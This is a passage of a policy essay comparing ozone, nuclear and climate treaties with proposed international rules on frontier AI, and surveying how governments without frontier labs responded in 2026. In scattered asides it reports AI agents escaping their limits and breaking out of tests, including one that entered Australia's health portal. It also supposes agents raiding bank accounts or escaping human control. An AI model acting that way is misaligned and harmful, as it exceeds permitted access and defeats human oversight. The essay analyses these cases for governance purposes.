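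The Protocol allowed poorer countries that used only small amounts of CFCs to increase their consumption, up to a limit, for ten years before they had to cut it. This grace period did not persuade China or India to join, because it postponed the cost of switching without covering any of it. It also left room for a dangerous rise in production. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double the world's 1986 CFC production even if all four obeyed the rules.

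Members of the Montreal Protocol met in London in June 1990 to repair the agreement. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records one developing country's complaint that its CFC quota had forced it to turn away investors. Others wanted more money and technology, and one thought the technology should be free. Several countries at high latitudes, by contrast, were especially worried about their own exposure.

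The result was the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. Under UNEP's *Decision II/8* (1990), contributions had to come on top of other aid, so donors could not relabel money they were already giving. The committee in charge had seven members from industrialised countries and seven from developing ones, including Ghana and Egypt. This gave developing countries a much larger share of power than latecomers would have under MIRI's draft agreement on AI. The London meeting also strengthened the duty to transfer technology and set 2000 as the date for industrialised countries to stop using CFCs, with developing countries to follow ten years later.

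The Fund began with a three-year budget of $160 million, and donors were willing to pay more if the large holdouts joined. Britain, for example, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. China announced its accession in June 1991, and members increased the Fund to $200 million at the same meeting, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. India joined in June 1992, and the total was $240 million by that December (Hansard, 1992).

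Besides offering payments, members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the Protocol. Pfluger thinks both the payments and the threat of sanctions were necessary. China and India may have joined for different reasons. China's scientists wanted to protect the ozone layer, and its environmental agency saw a chance to gain influence, so China looks more like a worried state that wanted somebody else to pay. India's environment ministry regarded the phase-out as costly and unpopular, and its scientists preferred to work on local pollution, so India may have joined mainly for the money and to avoid sanctions.

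Smaller countries had less to bargain with. Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana had already joined the Montreal Protocol when delegates met in London to create its Multilateral Fund. They could still receive money from the Fund, but rich countries had agreed to pay because they expected China and India to build many more refrigerators that used ozone-depleting chemicals.

### Did the money arrive?

Many countries had not paid their contributions by late 1992, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*. The Indian magazine Down To Earth complained in *The phase continues* (1995) that India had received just over $10 million towards a phase-out that it expected to cost $2 billion. *The Montreal Protocol*, an assessment by the Indian non-profit Development Alternatives, puts the cost lower, at $1.6 billion, but the Fund had approved only about $24 million for India in four years.

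The Fund's commitments up to 1999 had grown to $1 billion by the end of 1997, according to Hansard (1997), and it had just approved $62 million to help China phase out halons, fire-extinguisher chemicals that damage the ozone layer even more than CFCs. UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) reports that by 2011 developing countries had cut their use of ozone-depleting substances by more than 87 per cent. The early Indian estimates were probably too high, though Indian businesses may have paid for part of the switch.

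The Montreal Protocol's benefits extended well beyond the countries most worried about ozone loss. Van Dijk, Slaper and colleagues (2012) estimate in *Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol* that by 2030 the Protocol will prevent two million cases of skin cancer a year worldwide.

### Nuclear weapons: a promise without a deadline

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear materials.

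In return, these states were promised access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, such as electricity and medicine, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm. Several non-nuclear states also refused to give up the weapons permanently in exchange for a promise, so the treaty initially ran for only 25 years.

Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up little by joining, since they had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. They also gained security that did not depend on the superpowers' good faith, because a country that renounces nuclear weapons is much safer if its neighbours do too. Nigeria and Norway both joined before the treaty took effect. India never joined, because it had a nuclear-armed neighbour in China and objected to permanently dividing countries into those allowed nuclear weapons and those forbidden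 them. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear power in 1998.

The treaty therefore entrenched the nuclear powers and also made most other states safer. A red line on AI could do both, so the objection that it would entrench the leading powers and the reply that other states share an interest in it may both be right.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology was better kept than its promise of disarmament. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* recommends the IAEA's combination of inspections and technical help as a model for AI. But the world's stockpile grew from roughly 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature to about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to about 12,000, but the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty all keep their weapons and are modernising them.

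Non-nuclear states had their greatest influence in 1995, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term ended. They agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, partly in return for a promise to complete a ban on nuclear tests. Governments adopted the test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect because the United States and several other countries that must ratify it have not done so. Since the extension was indefinite, the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse.

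The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, also sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice in 2014 for failing to pursue disarmament. Only three of the cases went ahead, because the other six states did not accept the court's jurisdiction. In 2016, the court dismissed those three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, so it never ruled on whether the states had broken their obligations.

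A latecomer negotiating over AI would have good reason to remember this. If it gave up frontier AI at once in return for a later share of the benefits, the frontier powers would get what they wanted before they had to deliver anything. The latecomer would be safer if it received its share in stages, or if the rule expired unless the latecomers renewed it.

### How non-nuclear states used their own exposure

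In the 2010s, non-nuclear states began to make the shared-interest argument themselves. They reasoned that if a nuclear war would kill people in countries that had no part in it, those countries were entitled to help decide what happened to the weapons. Norway hosted the first conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013, and Mexico and Austria hosted two more in 2014. Delegates heard from survivors and doctors, and from scientists who had modelled how smoke from burning cities would affect harvests.

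The campaign led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. It took effect in January 2021 and bans its members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons.

The most detailed estimates of this exposure came in 2022, when Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published a study in *Nature Food* of how much food each country could produce after a nuclear war. They assumed that soot would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years, then simulated the effect on crops and fisheries. If international trade stopped, a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion.

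The results vary widely by country. In a scenario with 27 million tonnes of soot, food production fell by 30 to 86 per cent in China, Russia, the United States, France, Britain and North Korea, all in the middle or high latitudes. It fell by less than 10 per cent in India, Pakistan and Israel. Australia and New Zealand could still feed themselves even in the largest war scenario. Many countries in Africa and the Middle East would be in danger because they import much of their food and exporters would have little to sell.

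These figures depend heavily on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a regional war and found a much smaller effect on the climate. But even if a low estimate is right, states that had no say in the war would face some of its consequences.

Exposure to the danger was not enough to make governments join the ban on nuclear weapons. Nigeria ratified the treaty in 2020. Norway, which had hosted the first conference, stayed out because it belongs to NATO and relies on American nuclear weapons, which its government thought protected the country from attack. Norwegians were no safer from the famine a nuclear war could cause. Close allies of the United States might likewise oppose a red line on AI if they expected an American superintelligence to defend them.

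None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its supporters hope to make the weapons less acceptable over time, and they may succeed, but so far they have not persuaded any of the nine to disarm. They also lack the leverage that China and India had over the Montreal Protocol. Those two countries could have undone the protocol by producing CFCs, so rich countries had to offer them something. An AI treaty between countries like Nigeria, without the frontier powers, would have the same weakness as the nuclear ban.

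### Climate: those who suffer most may still want to develop

The harm from climate change is especially unfair because rich countries are largely responsible for it, while poorer ones, Sunstein notes, are likely to be quite vulnerable to it. A farmer in the Sahel who has never owned a car may lose a harvest because of more than a century of emissions from Europe and North America.

Governments adopted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities in the UN climate convention of 1992. Under this principle, every state must protect the climate, but how much it must do depends on how much it contributed to the problem and what it can afford. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, points out that the ozone agreement of 1990 already followed the same principle, requiring rich countries to act first and help the others pay.

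The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle strictly, setting binding emissions limits for industrialised countries and none for developing ones, including China and India. The United States refused to ratify it. Sunstein argues that American officials expected Kyoto to cost their country much more than it would gain, whereas they had expected enormous benefits from the ozone agreement at a low cost. China's exemption made it even harder to win support for Kyoto in Washington, especially as China was about to become the world's largest emitter.

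Developing countries insisted on their right to grow even though many of them would suffer badly from warming. One reason was that a small country's emissions hardly affect its own climate, which is the free-rider problem again. Another was that fossil fuels were the cheapest way to provide electricity and jobs, as they had been for rich countries.

Development can also protect people from the danger itself. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Another very powerful cyclone in 2007 killed a few thousand, after the country had built shelters and a warning system. A government that gave up economic growth to slow warming slightly could leave its people more exposed to storms.

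This last reason only partly applies to AI. A richer Nigeria would cope better with a limited incident, but wealth would not help it survive human extinction. Governments used to thinking about climate may therefore overestimate how much development would protect them from the worst outcome.

The countries most exposed to climate change have also taken different sides, and what they would lose under strict limits has mattered at least as much as their exposure. Small island states have demanded such limits because rising seas threaten their existence and they have few coal mines or oil fields to close. India is very vulnerable to heat and floods, but it relies on coal for most of its electricity. At the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, it got a promise to "phase out" coal power weakened to "phase down", despite protests from island states.

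The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced Kyoto's division between developed and developing countries with targets that each government chooses for itself, so almost every state could accept it. Poorer countries also relied on an earlier pledge by rich countries to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. By the OECD's count, rich countries first reached that figure in 2022.

For AI, differentiated responsibilities could mean that the United States and China stop first, pay for inspections and guarantee others access to existing models. But the Kyoto Protocol's fixed list of countries is a bad example, because China was still classed as a developing country after its emissions overtook America's. An exemption for latecomers to AI could become outdated much faster, so it would be better to tie each state's duties to the capability of the models its companies train.

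### How far do these cases apply to AI?

Governments had direct evidence of some earlier shared dangers. By 1987 the ozone hole over Antarctica had grown to the size of the United States, and any government could study the measurements. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, and thermometers record global warming. The AI incidents of 2026 show that agents can escape their limits, but nobody can measure how close the world is to a global loss of control, and the AI companies hold much of the best evidence. Nuclear winter is closer to AI loss of control in this respect, because nobody has observed one and predictions of it rest entirely on models.

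The ozone agreement also benefited from good substitutes. As Pfluger points out, people did not care which coolant their refrigerator used as long as it worked. A ban on self-replicating AI could be almost as painless, because a clinic does not need a model that copies itself. A broad halt would be more like giving up fossil fuels before having another source of power, because existing models might not make the medical discoveries that a better one would. Peaceful nuclear technology is a poor comparison because inspectors can measure whether a country has enriched uranium beyond what a power station needs, whereas the same AI model might design both a vaccine and a way to escape human control.

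Latecomers have less bargaining power over AI because so few companies can make what it requires. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that each type of sensitive nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the supply chain for AI computing hardware have only one to three. Nigeria cannot threaten to undo an AI agreement the way China and India could have undone the Montreal Protocol, so it might get less help even if its claim is just as fair.

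All three earlier agreements were also slow. Thirteen years passed between the first scientific warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and developing countries then had until 2010 to stop using them. The nuclear regime took decades to build. Christiano's warning about AI covers the next three years. A ten-year grace period could last longer than the period of danger, and it would be reckless if it allowed a company to build a superintelligence before it ended. A safer version would let latecomers train models as fast as they could, but only up to the level of today's frontier.

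These dangers differ most importantly in whether the world can recover from a delay. The US agency NOAA expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. China and India held out for about four or five years, got a better agreement, and did little lasting harm by waiting. Climate change is harder to undo, because much of the carbon dioxide from a power station stays in the air for centuries, but each year's emissions add only a little to the damage. Nuclear war is the closest match to losing control of AI, since every year without disarmament carries some chance of an irreversible catastrophe.

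A latecomer that refused to sign an AI agreement for five years might get a fund of its own, but AI that escaped human control might kill everyone first. The frontier powers would run the same risk if they spent those years bargaining for a smaller fund.

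## What have states without frontier labs said and done about loss of control?

During the main week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to figures from the UN's technology envoy published in Global Issues. Some wanted governments to bring frontier AI under control, some wanted a share of the technology or a part in writing the rules, and several wanted all three.

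### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders from 20 states and the European Commission had endorsed it by then. In the text, which Stubb published the same day, they declare that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control" and make three demands.

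The first is for companies to test every frontier model before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. The second is for governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The third is for UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

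The leaders propose no red lines or bans, and a model crossing one of the thresholds would lead only to a meeting. Støre came closest to asking for a slowdown. In the press release for the launch, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), he says that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them.

Fifteen of the 20 states are rich. The other five are Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye. Six of the 20 are Nordic or Baltic, so Stubb and Støre may have asked their neighbours first. The list included no low-income country and no country in Latin America or South Asia. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the states missing from it on 22 September. By 20 November, the Commission and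 32 states, about a sixth of the UN's members, had signed.

The leaders promise to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, so Kenya's president, William Ruto, could sign without choosing between safety and development. They do not say who would pay for trusted evaluation in every region. A Kenyan regulator that wanted to test a frontier model would still need money, computing power and a company willing to give it access.

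### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron persuaded companies to sign a declaration alongside governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and ten companies. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or the Chinese developers. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

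The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models that will cover misuse and the risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. The repository could be useful to a government that cannot run such tests itself, such as Ghana's, though its value depends largely on who decides which results are sensitive.

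Another commitment is to obey safety standards that competent national authorities have "established or recognized". A country without the staff to write its own standards could perhaps recognise those of another authority, such as the European Union. It would still need a national authority with some power to enforce them against companies.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by Government.nl, begins by reaffirming the signatories' "shared interest". They mean an interest in building advanced AI that is safe, useful and widely available, whereas advocates of red lines mean an interest in preventing a disaster, which might require companies to stop building. OpenAI can easily endorse the signatories' version, but a government that wants a halt might reject it.

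*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms. It also reports that the French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The companies' promise resembles the Global Call's "termination principle", but the principle would make it illegal to build a system without a shutdown mechanism.

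Small differences between published versions suggest that the text was still being edited on the day of its release. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version leaves the word out. This may be only an editing slip, but verification matters a great deal to states without frontier labs because they have no other way of knowing whether a foreign lab has kept its promises.

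In a video message to a summit in Barbados, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles in return for access to markets. As with other conditions on market access, the European Union could enforce this more easily than a small country acting alone.

### What Barbados asked for

Barbados and the UN hosted that summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. It was the first of these events held in a small developing state. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They excluded military uses of AI from the discussion and planned no negotiated text.

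On that occasion, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, with help for countries that could not implement these alone. Three days earlier, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, and said it was "not a treaty" and not regulation.

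In the risk formula, this would mostly raise coping capacity. A health ministry that can test a model in its own language may notice a fault before it harms patients, which helps with limited incidents. Independent oversight of advanced models could also lower the probability of a global loss of control, but only if the labs and their governments accepted it.

Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which would pay for skills and equipment with no rule attached. Under the ozone fund, by contrast, rich countries covered the cost to India and China of obeying a rule. Latecomers might find the AI fund more attractive, but donors would get less for their money.

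The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the most specific demands. An interviewer asked whether a lab should pay when its agents break into a Barbadian bank, and whether her government needed a "kill switch" to block a lab's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and said that the power to stop using a model had to be "a condition of the sale".

Suppose Barbadian banks used an AI model that began moving customers' money without permission. With a switch of this kind, the government could cut off the model at once, without first having to reach an engineer in San Francisco. This would be useful to Barbados because the island is digitised and has few specialists of its own.

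The switch would not have helped Australia in June. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's health portal was running in an internal company test, so Australia had no sale to attach a condition to. A switch in Bridgetown would also not stop copies of a model running in other countries, so it is a weak defence against global loss of control.

Mottley's other demand, that labs pay for the damage their agents do, is broader because it would give labs a reason to be careful even with agents that Barbados has never bought or heard of. But Barbados would struggle to collect the money, since its courts have little power over a company with no property there. Liability also can't deter a lab from taking a small risk of human extinction, because no one would be alive to sue.

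### Support with conditions

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects remarks by eleven governments during the September meetings. None of the quoted remarks mentions losing control of AI, although two of the eleven governments had just signed the Call for Control.

| Government | Signed the Call for Control at its launch? | What its speaker wanted |
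|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Yes | A UN convention on AI |
| South Africa | Yes | An African role in shaping the rules |
| Barbados | No | Rules that every state has had the chance to shape |
| Pakistan | No | No "gatekeeping" if frontier AI slows down |
| DR Congo | No | A fund to build capacity, and no "intelligence divide" |
| Bangladesh | No | Technology transfer, training and affordable access |
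| South Korea | No | A global hub so that no country misses the basic benefits |
| Japan | No | Use of existing international principles |
| India | No | Each nation's right to develop its own models |
| Nigeria | No | AI for health, education, farming and government |
| Argentina | No | No regulation in advance |

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" by a few countries or companies. His concern resembles the entrenchment objection, but he presents it as a condition for slowing down, not a reason to refuse.

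Pakistan had already made a similar argument before the incidents of 2026. In September 2025, its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Council that AI must not become a tool of "technological monopoly". He also wanted governments to prohibit "applications without meaningful human control", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability*. He was speaking mainly about military AI, so this prohibition would be a red line on use. Still, his speech suggests that Pakistan objects more to unequal prohibitions than to prohibitions themselves.

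Dar's condition would rule out some proposals for a halt and allow others. A ceiling that stopped American and Chinese labs but left existing models cheap and available would probably meet it. Export controls on AI chips would look a lot like gatekeeping to a country that has never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and has long faced controls on what it may buy.

The Democratic Republic of Congo emphasized who writes the rules. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". According to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, she added that they should not just receive standards they had little part in creating. Wagner did not object to standards themselves. MIRI's draft agreement would not address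 her concern, because its council initially consists of the United States and China. A committee divided equally between rich and poor countries, like the one that ran the ozone fund, might address it.

The Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to her country's cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also brought up African minerals. Both seem to think these minerals entitle their countries to a larger share of the industry. The minerals may be enough to get them a refinery or a factory, but they give these countries only limited power to stop a frontier lab.

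Lamola spoke three days after his president, Cyril Ramaphosa, had signed the Call for Control. South Africa therefore supports control while also demanding a larger say. Türkiye also went further than the document it had signed, which asks governments only to explore an institution. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan wanted them to move faster towards a binding legal framework.

In her speech to the General Assembly, Mottley argued that because AI "will affect every State", every state should have the opportunity to shape its rules. She treated exposure as a reason to give latecomers a vote, as did the non-nuclear states that campaigned against nuclear weapons. Advocates of red lines usually cite exposure as a reason for latecomers to accept a rule.

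### Access first

India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation" to shape its AI ecosystem and develop its own models in line with national goals. A year earlier, the Indian diplomat George told the Security Council that governments should avoid "stigmatisation of technologies" and must not restrict access for development (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). George also acknowledged that AI carries risks and supported appropriate regulation of military AI.

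India's position would conflict with some red lines but not others. A ban on self-replicating AI would still let Indian companies train their own models, but MIRI's draft agreement, with its American and Chinese inspectors, would not. India's record on nuclear weapons suggests that it would reject a permanent division between countries that may build frontier AI and those that may not, even if it accepted that the danger was real.

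Argentina, by contrast, objects to government control over AI innovation itself, so a fairer treaty would not answer its objection, even if it gave Argentina a veto and generous payments. President Javier Milei told the General Assembly that such control means giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He offered AI companies tax incentives, limited liability if they operate with AI agents, and a commitment not to regulate in advance.

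This puts Argentina directly at odds with Barbados over who should pay for a limited incident. If a company ran its agents from Buenos Aires and one of them emptied bank accounts in Bridgetown, Mottley would want the company to pay, but Milei's limits on liability might protect it.

### What Nigeria's address says about danger

In September, Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, delivered the sharpest rejection of AI fears on behalf of President Bola Tinubu. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he said. The full text, in Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), gives reason to doubt that the government has considered the danger and decided to accept it, though the quotation sounds that way.

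Shettima said an invention can be destructive or beneficial, depending on its purposes and its users' judgement. He compared AI to a knife, which an attacker can use to kill and a surgeon to save a life. He thought much of the anxiety about AI reflected distrust between people.

In this speech, Nigeria's government compared AI to a knife. The comparison works for misuse but leaves out loss of control, because a knife has no goals and does not act when nobody is holding it. The government therefore said nothing in the speech about the risk of losing control of AI, including whether it accepts that risk for the sake of development.

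Nigeria is not unusual in this. A year earlier, speakers at the Security Council called AI a "double-edged sword" and warned that its misuse or use as a weapon could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. That warning was also about what people might do with AI.

Elsewhere in the address, Shettima accepted most of what advocates of red lines would need for their argument. He said that geography "offers no exemption from the consequences of a fractured world", though he was talking about wars, not AI. He later said that no nation can completely secure itself against dangers beyond its borders. His examples included cyberattacks, the most likely way for a limited incident to reach Nigeria.

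Shettima went further on climate change. He said Africa produces less than 4 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions yet suffers disproportionately from them, and deserves finance based on "equity and shared responsibility rather than charity". He could have made the same argument about AI, since Nigeria builds none of the models that could escape control, but he did not. Someone who wanted Nigeria's support for a red line might do better to start from this part of the speech than from warnings about extinction, and to offer a rule that included funding for Nigerian hospitals to use AI.

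The speech is also weak evidence of Nigeria's policy. Shettima spent only two short paragraphs on AI, between climate change and debt, and used the second to invite the world to work with young Nigerians. His government treats risk more seriously in its published AI strategy than his remark about paranoia suggests.

### What African governments wrote before the autumn

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) reviews AI strategies from 13 African countries and the African Union, and 35 speeches, press releases and other statements from 2023 to 2026. It rates each strategy on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and how specific its plans are.

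Every strategy got the highest rating for development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco rated high, with Kenya, Ghana, Rwanda, Ethiopia and the African Union just below them. South Africa was in the middle, and Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania rated low. Nigeria's strategy contains a formal framework for assessing and classifying risks.

Even the highly rated strategies mostly deal with disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks, as opposed to "structural" risks such as the concentration of power and AI systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Both the strategies and the speeches largely omit the structural risks. This fits Shettima's address, which expressed Nigeria's concern about cyberattacks but not about AI that nobody controls.

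A government's speeches and strategies can differ. Ethiopia's strategy rated fairly well on safety, but its leaders' statements rated low, and Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed has said that "our slumber worries me more than AI". A speech to investors and a strategy drafted by officials have different audiences, so neither reliably shows what a government would do in a negotiation.

The study relies on only two people's judgements and a small sample of speeches, and they had to leave out some material because of language. It also appeared in July, before most governments knew about the AI agents that had been breaking out of tests that summer. Iluobe and Selvan point out that its picture of Africa as a whole may be too favourable, because most African states have no AI strategy.

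They consider whether these governments are rationally treating AI safety as a luxury that can wait until people have clinics and electricity, but they think this is only part of the explanation. One of their reasons is that AI already does harm in Africa, for example through fake audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election. That harm is a good reason to regulate disinformation now, but it doesn't help a finance minister decide how much to spend on preventing a global loss of control.

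Their practical explanation is more convincing. A politician who appears in a fake video has a clear reason to demand a law, and existing regulators know roughly how to write one. Misaligned superintelligence has not yet harmed anyone in Zambia, and an official who took the danger seriously would struggle to find a Zambian policy that reduced it. Officials may neglect the risk as much because they have little influence over it as because they are unconcerned.

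Iluobe and Selvan conclude that the trade-off between innovation and safety is "largely artificial". They are often right about immediate risks, because a chatbot that gives Nigerian patients bad advice is both unsafe and useless. It is much less clear that they are right about a broad halt, which could delay a medicine that only a better model would discover.

### Do campaigners and the public want something different?

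Some civil-society groups in poorer countries have asked for red lines on AI, though their governments have not. In May 2026, the Global South Alliance (2026) asked the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to establish red lines for developing and deploying AI, and to give campaigners from the Global South a meaningful role in its work. The Alliance argued that the risks and harms of AI fall disproportionately on the Global South.

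However, loss of control is not among its main concerns. In July, it and another network made five demands in Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). The groups want to end what they call AI extractivism, which includes badly paid data work and the use of poor countries' minerals, land and water. They also want companies held responsible for harm, a fair system for governing data, public investment in computing power, and common but differentiated responsibilities like those in the climate convention.

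These demands are closer to what governments say than the request for red lines suggests. Wagner and the Alliance both object to poor countries supplying an industry that others control, and Shettima would surely welcome publicly funded computing power. The groups are harsher about companies. They point out that American and Chinese corporations control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and they regard the present order as illegitimate.

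A rule against self-replicating AI would meet almost none of the five demands. The groups might support it anyway, but advocates claim too much if they cite them as evidence that the Global South fears losing control of AI. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* is a more direct appeal to stop frontier AI everywhere.

Opinion polls cover more people but rarely include questions about loss of control. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries and a separate American sample. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16 per cent were more excited, and 42 per cent felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50 per cent, and lowest in South Korea,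 at 16 per cent.

Many people in poorer countries had heard little about AI. About half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan had heard a lot about it, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. Governments in poorer countries can hardly be following settled public opinion when they choose between safety and access.

An older and much larger poll found that concern about AI does not simply rise with wealth. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) analysed answers from about 154,000 people in 142 countries. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 49 per cent expected AI to do mostly harm over the next twenty years, slightly more than in North America. In East Asia, only 11 per cent did. Milei's enthusiasm may therefore not be typical of his region, though the interviews took place in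 2019, before most people had used a chatbot.

Neither poll can show whether people want a red line. A Kenyan who fears losing a call-centre job and one who fears extinction would give Pew the same answer, but they might want quite different laws.

### How much does a signature prove?

The leaders who signed the Call for Control gave up very little. The duty to test models would fall on frontier companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, and Iceland has no such models to test. The United Arab Emirates' signature is slightly stronger evidence because the country trains its own models and hosts American data centres. Mandatory testing could one day delay the release of an Emirati model, and an institution with verification powers might want to inspect facilities there.

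Kenya signed, belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and is drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined. Together, these are good evidence that its government takes AI risk in general seriously. But Nigeria is drafting similarly demanding duties and was not among the first signatories, so a government's absence from that list does not show that it opposes regulation.

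A state's silence is even harder to interpret. Guterres said 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI. A small state's UN mission may have five diplomats, who also have to follow fisheries, debt and sea-level rise. If such a state did not sign in September, its diplomats may have had nobody to advise them on whether "capability thresholds" were a good idea. Twelve more states joined within two months, which suggests some of the states that didn't sign at first needed only time or an invitation.

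The list of signatories also doesn't show that rich countries accept less risk than poor ones. Most of the first signatories were rich, which the break-even calculations might predict if poor countries had more to gain from AI. But rich countries also have more diplomats, and the two leaders who collected the signatures were both Nordic. Japan and South Korea were absent despite being rich, and Kenya, which is much poorer, was present. Some absent countries, particularly India, may also have been holding out for a better deal.

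Better evidence would come from governments that gave something up. A rich signatory could contribute to Guterres's proposed fund. A poorer one could refuse to buy AI for its ministries until independent evaluators had tested it, even if its officials might have to wait for the newest model.

The frontier powers have given latecomers little reason to make such sacrifices. In September, President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the Security Council to cooperate on managing the technology. Officials in countries such as Nigeria could reasonably be unsure which Americans to believe. Trump softened somewhat in early November, saying "I don't mind guardrails" provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign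 leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

China was absent from the Call for Control at its launch, and no Chinese company was among the first to sign the Paris Call. The two powers have agreed to exchange information on AI dangers, and each sent people to Bridgetown or planned to. But a latecomer that limited its own AI in 2026 would have had no assurance that either would do the same.

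This record also weakens one version of the entrenchment objection, that red lines are mainly a device for preserving the American and Chinese lead. If they were, we would expect Washington and Beijing to promote them. In the autumn of 2026, the governments pressing hardest for control were Finland, Norway and Barbados, none of which has a frontier lab to protect. Pakistan could still object that Norway can pay for evaluators and inspectors and wait a long time for better models, while the same rule might be expensive for Pakistan.
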